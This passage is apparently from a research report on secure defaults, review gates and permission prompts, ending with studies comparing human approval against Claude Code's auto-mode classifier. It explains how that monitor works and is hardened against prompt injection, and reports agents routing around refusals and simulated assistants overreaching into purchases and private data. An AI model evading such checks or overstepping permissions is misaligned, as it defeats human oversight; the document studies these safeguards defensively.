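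Android was able to achieve this while leaving most of its old code alone because flaws become rarer as code ages and people find and fix them. If the average flaw survives for λ years, code that is *t* years old has e^(−t/λ) of its original flaws per line. With λ = 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation of the change, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about one seventh, of its original flaws per line. That matches what Google saw in Android and its browser Chrome, but data from a large study of open-source projects imply a smaller drop, to between a third and a quarter. In both cases, most of the danger is in recent code, so changing how people write new code removes most of it within a few years.

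Vander Stoep estimates about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. But the Rust figure is based on one flaw in about five million lines, and Google fixed that flaw before release. Android's default memory manager would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, and it also made the flaw cause a visible crash, which helped Google find it.

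Age could bias this comparison in either direction. Rust code in Android is fairly new, and new code has more flaws per line, which counts against Rust. But people have had less time to find those flaws, which makes Rust look better than it is. With λ = 2.5, people would have found only about 55% of the flaws in two-year-old code. A count of one is also very imprecise, since the expected number could plausibly be as high as 5.6. The table shows how much these two problems could matter.

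| Assumption | Flaws per million lines of Rust | How many times lower than C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate as published | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Half the flaws are still undiscovered | 0.4 | 2,500 |
| The one flaw was a lucky low count | 1.1 | 900 |
| Both | 2.2 | 450 |

Some of the gap could also come from the choice of projects, if developers mostly used Rust for easier ones. C and C++ dominate the parts of Android closest to the hardware, where mistakes are easy to make, and Android got its first production Rust driver only with a recent version of its kernel. But the difference in difficulty would have to be enormous to explain a gap of several hundred times. The unsafe blocks provide another check, because at the C and C++ rate those 200,000 lines, about 4% of the Rust code, should alone have contained about 200 flaws.

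The evidence that Rust is also faster to work with is weaker. For medium and large changes, developers rolled back Rust changes, withdrawing them after they caused trouble, about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by developers on the Android platform, many of whom write both languages. But the developers or their teams chose the language. People who took up Rust early may be unusually skilled, and a new component is easier to change correctly than an old one that many other parts depend on.

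Skilled early adopters don't seem to explain the result, because Rust's rollback rate kept falling as more ordinary developers joined them, even after Rust overtook C++ in new code. Matching changes by size doesn't remove the difference between new and old components, so the fourfold figure may partly reflect the kind of work developers did in Rust. But nothing in the data suggests that Rust slowed them down.

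Even so, Android still allows new C++, and in the first three quarters of 2025 its developers added only slightly more Rust than C++, counting lines added minus lines deleted. Rust seems to be both safer and faster, but after six years as a supported option it made up only about half of the new systems code. By contrast, Google's compiler ban on unsafe web functions covered all new JavaScript at once, apart from the exceptions.

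### GitHub's second login step

GitHub hosts code that many other companies use in their programs, so an attacker who takes over one developer's account can do damage far beyond it. Since 2013 GitHub has offered two-factor login, which asks for something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. *GitHub to Developers* (Rashid, 2022) reports that only 16.5% of active GitHub users had turned it on by May 2022. On npm, GitHub's library of JavaScript packages, the figure was 6.44%. Fewer than 10% of active Gmail accounts used two-factor login seven years after Google introduced it.

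GitHub then made two-factor login compulsory in stages. It started in February 2022 with the maintainers of the 100 most popular npm packages, extended the rule to the top 500 that May, and began applying it to groups of code contributors on GitHub itself in March 2023. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied. GitHub calls this an "opt-in rate", but the rule is a mandate rather than a default, because contributors who refused would lose access. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people would have kept two-factor login if GitHub had switched it on and let them turn it off.

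Two-factor login grew less across the whole site, rising by 54% among all active contributors. If it started near 16.5%, that would take it to about 25%, though the two figures count users differently. In 2022 GitHub said that everyone who contributes code would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. In 2024 it was still looking for ways to extend the rule, and noted that the requirements were not designed to cover every user. GitHub had started with the people whose accounts could do the most harm, so the rule probably covered a larger share of the risk than of the users.

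GitHub spent about a year preparing, which seems to have helped. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third even as more people used it. GitHub also asks people to check their settings 28 days after setting up two-factor login, which helped a quarter of users fix a mistake or replace a lost device before they lost access to their accounts. These figures measure whether people set up the safeguard, and GitHub gives no estimate of how many account takeovers it prevented.

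### Microsoft's security defaults

Microsoft provides login systems for organisations and gives each one a "tenant", a separate area with its own users and administrators. When Microsoft first offered all tenants an optional second login step, fewer than 2% of monthly active users had it, according to Miller (2025), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft. In October 2019 Microsoft began to turn on a package called security defaults in every new tenant. With the package on, administrators need a second step every time they log in, while other users need one only in some cases, depending on factors such as their location or device.

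An administrator can switch the package off for the whole organisation, but an ordinary employee cannot. The setting is therefore a default for the administrator but mandatory for everyone else, which helps explain how it protected so many people who had ignored the option.

Microsoft says that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers on free tenants and that 94% of those customers keep them on. The other 6% are not necessarily less safe. Security defaults can't run alongside Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for setting more detailed login rules, so an organisation that wants those rules has to turn security defaults off.

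*Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022), by Microsoft's then director of identity security, provides the evidence on actual harm. It reports that more than 30 million organisations had security defaults by that time, and that they experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. The protected organisations were mostly newer, however, and may have been less attractive targets than large, established companies. On the other hand, the overall figure includes the protected organisations, which makes the gap look smaller. Weinert also says that organisations without security staff suffer the most break-ins, and many of those probably rely on the default, so the protected group may have been at higher risk to begin with. Only a comparison of similar organisations would show whether the 80% is too high or too low.

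Weinert also reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts have no second login step. Rashid quotes Microsoft as saying that the step would prevent 99.9% of breaches, but that does not follow. If 2% of accounts had the step and it did nothing, 98% of hacked accounts would still lack it. For the figure to reach 99.9%, the step would have to cut an account's risk by about 95%. That is a very large effect, and if more than 2% of accounts had the step, the same 99.9% would imply a larger one. Some of the difference in risk may arise because careful people are more likely to turn the step on.

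For almost three years the default did not apply to organisations that had joined before October 2019. In June 2022 Microsoft began to extend it to those that had never changed their security settings, starting with the ones least likely to have trouble, such as organisations that no longer used outdated login software. Administrators saw a prompt and could accept the change, opt out, or postpone it for up to 14 days, after which their users had another 14 days to register. Microsoft expected this to protect another 60 million accounts.

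### Chrome and the web's unfinished move to encryption

Chrome's recent change came after an earlier migration to encrypted connections had stalled. Websites whose addresses begin with "https" encrypt their connection to the visitor. If an address begins with "http", an attacker on the same network can read or alter the page in transit. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome were encrypted in 2015. The figure had reached 95% to 99% by around 2020, and then barely moved for five years.

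Part of the remainder was very hard to convert. Home routers and company intranets use private addresses, which exist separately on many networks, so no authority can confirm who owns one and issue the certificate that encryption needs. Excluding these addresses raises the encrypted share on Linux from 84% to nearly 97%. Some manufacturers also kept their set-up pages unencrypted because Chrome blocked encrypted pages from contacting the devices they were meant to configure. This security restriction slowed the move to encryption until Google added a permission that lets encrypted pages reach local devices.

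For many of the other sites, the change was not very difficult, but nobody had got round to it. Many used an unencrypted address only to redirect visitors to an encrypted one, so nobody noticed the problem. Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not Secure", but *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains why this had limited effect. People overlook the label, a redirect is too brief to show it, and it appears only after the connection has exposed the visitor's data.

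In 2022 Chrome added a stronger option, "Always Use Secure Connections", which tries encryption first and asks the user for permission before opening a site without it. Google tested this as the default for a small percentage of users, and announced in October 2025 that everyone would get it a year later. It also asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits to convert. In spring 2026 it planned to turn the setting on for more than a billion people who had already chosen Chrome's stricter protection against dangerous sites. The change for all users shipped on schedule, and DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed in October 2026 that the warning is on by default. People can still turn it off.

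This default adds a permission prompt, so Google had to avoid approval fatigue. Thompson and colleagues judged that a warning on every unencrypted visit, about one visit in 50, would be too disruptive. Chrome therefore exempts private addresses and repeats its warning about a public site only if the person has not visited it for at least two weeks. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early data from Google showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. By comparison, manual approval in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex would have interrupted someone for about one action in 14.

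The change has shipped and the prompts are rare, but it is too early to say how much safer it has made people. Google has given no figures on how many people click through the warning or how many attacks it has stopped. The stalled migration shows that a warning people can bypass can get most of the web to migrate and still leave the last few per cent unchanged for years.

### What the successful migrations had in common

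In the cases that worked, the safe choice caused people little trouble by the time the company required it. Google gave programmers safe functions before it banned the unsafe ones, GitHub redesigned its set-up process before it made two-factor login compulsory, and Chrome waited until few sites would trigger a warning. A company that imposes a rule before the safe choice is easy gives people a reason to look for a way around it.

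Exceptions were rare everywhere, but only Google's Safe Coding sent each one to an expert. Microsoft and Chrome let people opt out freely, and 94% of Microsoft's free customers kept the defaults. The policies may differ because an organisation that turns off security defaults mostly endangers itself, whereas a programmer who uses an unsafe function endangers everyone who visits the site. Google's experts also received fewer than eight requests a week, so they could give each one proper attention.

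The companies differed most in how they treated existing code and accounts. Google had engineers convert old web code, and Microsoft extended its secure defaults to older customers. Android mostly left its C++ code in place and focused on making Rust work alongside it. This was sensible for code, because people gradually find and fix its flaws. But an old account with only a password does not become safer with time, so someone has to change it.

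A company that abandons a migration to secure defaults has little reason to publish its numbers, so the published record probably makes such changes look easier than they are.

The blanket approval rules that people write for their agents stay just as dangerous until someone removes them, so they are more like old accounts than old code. Auto mode suspends such rules, which is closer to Microsoft's approach than to Android's.

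## Field data on approval boards, peer review and mandatory checklists

Google's security experts received so few requests for exceptions to the company's coding rules that they could study each one. Most review gates handle far more work. The four kinds commonly used by companies that release software differ in who does the reviewing.

| Gate | Who decides | What it covers | How it tends to fail |
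|---|---|---|---|
| Outside board | Managers or specialists from outside the team, often at a regular meeting | Every change | The reviewers know little about the work, and changes queue for the meeting |
| High-risk review | An expert or a board | Only the changes that someone has classed as risky | Somebody classes a dangerous change as routine |
| Peer review | A colleague on the same team | Each change, before it joins the shared code | The colleague is busy and approves without reading closely |
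| Automated test | A program that blocks the release if a check fails | Every change | The test finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for |

### Surveys of software teams

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, quotes the conclusions Forsgren, Humble and Kim drew from this research in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to get changes to customers, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. Forsgren, Humble and Kim call it "worse than having no change approval process at all". Johnston's employer, Kosli, sells tools that automate release checks and so benefits from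 that conclusion.

DORA's 2019 report again linked external approval to slower delivery, and it found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failures. It suggests that boards might make failures more likely because teams that have to wait for a weekly meeting save up their changes and release them together. If something then breaks, any of those changes could be the cause. DORA found support for this explanation in its data and recommends peer review during development, backed by automated tests that catch bad changes early.

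In these data, people describe their own teams at a single point in time, so the data can't show what happened after a company added or abolished a board. People also misremember or understate their failure rates, which makes a real link between boards and failure rates harder to see. Finding no link is therefore weak evidence that boards have no effect.

Fragile organisations may also be more likely to set up boards. DORA notes that companies often respond to unstable systems by adding heavier approvals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of changes would fail at fragile companies and 10% at sturdy ones. If only the fragile companies set up boards, and the boards halve their failures, every company reports 10%. The survey would then show no link between boards and failures, despite the boards' benefit. The favourable result for peer review has a similar weakness, because managers may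 be more likely to trust capable teams to review their own work.

The finding about speed is more secure, since waiting for a meeting takes time at any company. One can fairly conclude from DORA that boards cause delay without a demonstrated benefit. A survey of this kind cannot establish the book's stronger claim that no approval at all would be better.

### A million changes at British financial firms

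Records of actual changes don't rely on self-reporting. In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, published a review of over a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the FCA also examined 20,000 incidents and questioned the firms about their procedures.

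Many of the firms sent major changes to a change advisory board, the usual name for an outside board in this industry. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer (2021) adds that some had rejected none. The FCA said this raised questions about the boards' effectiveness. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) describes the approvals as "rubber-stamping" and suggests that firms overrated their own ability to assess risks.

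A high approval rate does not prove that a board fails to catch harmful changes, because most changes are harmless and a perfect board would approve most of them too. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and approves 92% of them. At the FCA's rate, about 35 of the 920 approved changes will cause incidents. If all 80 rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board caught 80 of 115 harmful changes, or 70%. If it picked the 80 at random, about three of them would have caused incidents, so it caught three of 38, or 8%.

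Even a board that rejects nothing may prevent some incidents. Engineers who know they will have to defend a change may test it more thoroughly, make it smaller or withdraw it before the meeting. A board can also move a change to another weekend so that it doesn't collide with one from a different team, and still record it as approved. The FCA suggested that boards may work more like flight control than inspection. A firm could test this by counting the changes that people withdrew or rewrote before the meeting, or by letting a random sample skip the board and comparing the results.

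Emergency changes come closest to a test of skipping the usual governance, because firms often have no time for it. Of these changes, 1.5% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. This doesn't show that governance is useless, since emergency fixes may be small and people pay close attention to a system that has just failed. The FCA was also unsure of the reason.

In the FCA's data, major changes caused about 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%, but made up only 7% or 8% of all changes. A gate that reviews only these high-risk changes therefore uses reviewers' time efficiently, but it misses the four fifths of incidents that came from changes nobody had classed as major. Something else has to catch those, and at this volume it will mostly be automated tests. Firms that released small changes often, and those that relied more on automation, had higher success rates. So did firms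 whose arrangements for governing change were more than a year old, which favours having some oversight. These are correlations between firms, and they may partly reflect old computer systems, which the FCA linked to failed changes and which also make frequent releases and automation harder.

### Surgical checklists

Hospitals offer a better test of a mandatory checkpoint, because they record deaths more reliably than companies record software failures. The World Health Organization designed a 19-item surgical checklist, which the operating team stops to go through together at set points. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the part of the body to be operated on.

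A 2009 study of eight hospitals compared patients before and after the hospitals adopted the surgical checklist. *Surgical checklists*, a review of how staff use it, reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%. Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, nearly all of which reported using it. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes that deaths fell by 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. A study of that size would have detected a 47% fall in deaths across the province.

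Part of the gap probably comes from the design of the 2009 study. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement in care over the same months would have been credited to the checklist. Some of the eight hospitals were in poorer countries, where surgery was already more dangerous and a simple list could prevent more deaths.

The other likely reason is that Ontario's hospitals reported their own checklist use. A nurse can tick 19 boxes while the surgeon is scrubbing in, and the hospital will record full compliance. The checkpoint is then in place but not working, like a sandbox that fails silently inside a container. A team that built a programme for hospitals in South Carolina worked from this diagnosis. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, the team describes uneven results when whole populations adopt the checklist and argues that it works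 only if surgical teams change how they behave. Their voluntary programme had twelve parts and required each hospital to form a leadership group of clinicians and executives.

Later studies mostly found smaller effects than the 2009 study, and some found none. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American one in which deaths were 0.9% before the checklist and 1% after. Wound infections in that study fell significantly in only one of seven surgical specialties, from 24.1% to 11.5% of bowel operations. With seven comparisons, one significant result by chance is not very surprising. Deaths fell by 23% in an Australian study. An Italian study found a 27% fall in deaths within 90 days of surgery but no difference within 30 days.

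Scotland provides the best evidence that a national checklist programme can work. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014, covering more than five million patients. Introducing the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. The surgical death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 while hospitals were introducing it and 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general rise in the quality of care can't easily explain the fall. But the checklist was part of a wider patient-safety programme, and the study can't separate their effects.

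The fall was fastest while hospitals were introducing the list, when training and management attention were probably greatest. That fits the South Carolina team's view. Hospitals that train staff to use a checklist seem to save lives with it, but a rule that only requires hospitals to report its use may achieve very little.

### Who reviews the code that AI writes

Software peer review now faces a similar test because AI can produce changes much faster than people can read them. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code people read.

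*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, from a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the period studied, the firm was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

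| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half. People commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, so the total amount of careful review went up. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

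The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved extra requests quickly. An approval without a comment can still follow a careful reading, but approval fatigue would produce this pattern.

He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality after the loss of human review. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change joined the code, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, though He and colleagues call this second result only suggestive. They also warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The quick approvals may never have caught much, or the automated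 reviewers may have replaced them successfully. It is also possible that the problems exist but will take longer than two weeks to appear, as security flaws often do.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects received no review. That figure can mislead on its own because projects differ greatly in how much they review anything. Within the same projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of those by people. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

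About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on work by people. Among pull requests that received any review, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones had only human reviewers. The other human comments range from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the study can't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

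Code that a developer writes with an AI tool may get the least attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of such pull requests were merged without any outside review or comment. Among developers who had contributed little to the code in question, accepted pull requests averaged 0.03 reviews with AI and 4.76 without it. One would expect newcomers' work to get more scrutiny, as it did when they worked without AI. However, the AI-assisted group contained only 692 accepted pull requests, and developers may have used AI mostly for small changes that needed little discussion.

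Other findings suggest the opposite. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. An eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues found that developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. People who do review AI-written code seem to spend at least as much effort on each change as before, but there are so many changes that a growing share have no human reader.

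### Amazon's "controlled friction"

Amazon is the clearest case of a company adding human approval after outages that reporters linked to AI, though it disputes much of the story. The first outage was in December 2025, when a service in its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, went down after an engineer used an AI agent with broader permissions than expected. Amazon blamed access control, not AI. The Stack reports that the company then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

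NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that outages on Amazon's shopping site led to about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March 2026 and 6.3 million on 5 March. Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to document changes and get them approved through an internal tool. An automated system also checked changes against the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called this "controlled friction".

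Reporters and Amazon disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported plan to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any approval rule specific to AI tools. It says that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal page. The two accounts are partly compatible because the reset applied to all changes on the critical systems, whether people or AI wrote them.

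The outage on 5 March is more instructive because, according to the internal documents, someone deployed the change that caused it without going through the existing formal approval process. Adding a second reviewer would not prevent this unless the release system also blocked any change without a recorded approval. Amazon said the AI-related outage happened because its systems let one mistake spread further than it should have, a problem that defaults should address. Treadwell presented the extra approvals as temporary while the company built more durable automated safeguards.

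Canadian Occupational Safety describes the reset as a large-scale experiment, but Amazon does not appear to have published any measured results. Fewer outages during the 90 days would be hard to attribute to the reset, because a run of outages is usually followed by a calmer period anyway. DORA's warning also applies, since slower approvals could have led teams to release changes in larger batches.

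### When a gate is worth its cost

For ordinary software changes, the evidence favours automated tests and peer review inside the team over an outside board. The DORA surveys and the FCA's records have different weaknesses but support similar advice. A board that approves every change has the least support, because it is certain to cause delays and nobody has shown that it reduces failures. An extra review for high-risk changes makes sense because those changes fail more than twice as often as the average. That review needs someone to sort changes by risk well, and few enough high-risk changes for the reviewer to read each one.

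AI-written code strengthens the case for choosing which changes people review. If a reviewer can comment carefully on only a few changes a month, a rule that a person must approve everything will mostly produce approvals without careful review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read. A company could then send its reviewers the changes to payments and logins, and leave the wording of help pages to automated checks.

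Some decisions still need a gate because nobody could have settled them beforehand. If a shop wants to let an AI agent issue refunds for the first time, automated tests can confirm that the agent calculates each refund correctly, but someone who understands the system has to decide whether it should be able to send out money at all. DORA notes that board members far removed from a change may not grasp its implications, so the best judge of a new kind of case is often a specialist who works close to the system.

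A gate also makes someone responsible. Financial rules commonly require that a person other than the author approve a change, so that nobody controls a whole process. Pinsent Masons notes that British managers can face action from the regulator if their firms keep failing in this area. A default doesn't assign responsibility in this way, because thousands of people may rely on a setting that somebody chose years ago. But accountability improves safety only if it makes approvers review more carefully, and the growth in approvals without comments suggests that naming an approver often doesn't have this effect.

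Finally, a gate can stop a whole project. Defaults and tests affect how people build something, but a project can pass every check and still be a bad idea. DORA would keep boards for this purpose, to weigh speed against business risk when a decision needs senior approval. AI companies' reviews before a model's release have a similar role. Such a review works only if the people presenting a project believe it could be rejected, and they have little reason to believe that at a firm whose board rejected nothing all year.

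## Experiments on human approval and automated checks for AI agents

A permission prompt is a very small review gate that is easier to test than an approval board or a code review. Company records can't show how many dangerous changes a reviewer let through, but researchers working with an agent can plant a dangerous action and test whether a person and an automated check each catch it.

### How auto mode replaces a permission prompt

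The developer at the invoicing company could instead give the rounding bug to Claude Code in auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program first applies any rules the developer has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular commands. It then allows actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive files. The agent can therefore read the invoicing code and change the rounding function without a check. Most other actions, such as running a program or contacting the network, go to a second model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

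The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block. By default these include releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging a code change that no person has approved. It then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and for evidence that the user asked for the action. The request must be specific. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch. Some blocks, such as the one on sending company secrets to an outside address, apply whatever the user says, and the developer would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

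Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent from arguing its way past the check and keeps text that an attacker plants in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier sometimes lacks the facts it needs. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's own jobs or made it up.

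When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit is meant to stop an agent from trying one route after another to the same result. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who saw this happen with ordinary approval prompts. After several refusals, the agent carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit those refusals had set.

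### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human approval. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

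The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

Requiring a person's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot. Asking an inattentive person to confirm everything auto mode approves would create many prompts and catch almost nothing extra.

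The testers' catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but the late group may also have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic has not said how many testers saw the command late, or whether it randomized the timing.

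Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, it published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and it reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The design has weaknesses too. The testers had no database of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they were easy cases for a classifier that compares actions with the user's requests. The study also didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands.

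Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Outside testers commissioned by Anthropic have attacked auto mode. The company strengthened the classifier in response to one of these exercises, and the classifier's miss rate on those deliberately difficult cases then fell from 12% to 7%.

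Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it depends on which sessions the systems flagged. In a hypothetical case, six of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in both modes, and the systems flag all six. If they flag 100 sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 250 in auto mode, serious harm would appear in 6% and 2.4% of flagged sessions, even though the two modes are equally safe.

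### Older research on repeated warnings

Long before AI agents, researchers had found that people stop paying attention to computer messages they see often. Psychologists call this weakening response to repetition habituation. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* links this "warning fatigue" to the brain's weaker response to a repeated image.

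If most of the decline comes within a few exposures, it may be over before a study starts to measure it, which matters for interpreting Anthropic's result. Habituation can also carry over from one message to another. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may ignore a new warning because it looks like notifications they already know. Anthropic's testers had probably clicked through thousands of similar boxes before the study, which may be why they caught so little even at the start.

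Better design can recover some attention. In laboratory experiments on mobile payments, *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that people took longer over a payment when a fraud warning appeared, most of all when the risk was moderate. Taking longer doesn't guarantee a better decision, though, and people may respond differently outside the laboratory after making many payments in a row.

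### Yan's test of three ways to give permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Yan preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 served its assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

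One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and passed the doubtful ones to participants. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How people gave permission | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
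|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action (34 people) | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful cases passed to the user (44 people) | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance (35 people) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The written rules did worst mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions in that group, 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The rules decided the other 46 without a prompt and blocked 31 (67%), twice the share that participants refused when prompted. Cautious people were more likely to write "never", so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of firm rules.

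People often chose "ask" even where "never" would have blocked all overreach without interfering with any task. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, yet only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, while 23 chose "ask". They did not know which actions were coming, and "ask" must have seemed like the careful choice.

The group with written rules also approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan can't say why, but people who had set rules may have felt that the danger was already under control. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, although they were not equally protected. Similarly, in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that 36 people who programmed with an agent often missed defects that passed the available tests, while remaining very confident.

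Yan's study was small, lasted about 11 minutes per person and had no real consequences. Assignment to groups was also only partly random. The software randomly assigned the people who made the first 100 submissions, but few of them ended up in the written-rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The original participants alone show a similar result, with written rules blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than approving every action. The gap between written rules and automated review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

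### Why people caught 14% in one study and 60% in the other

Session length explains some of the difference, but most of it must come from something else. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. Even early in the session, though, the testers caught only about 17%.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a coding agent's prompt usually shows only the command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt's content matters by asking 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary short prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original instructions, the relevant history and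 a statement of the combined effect.

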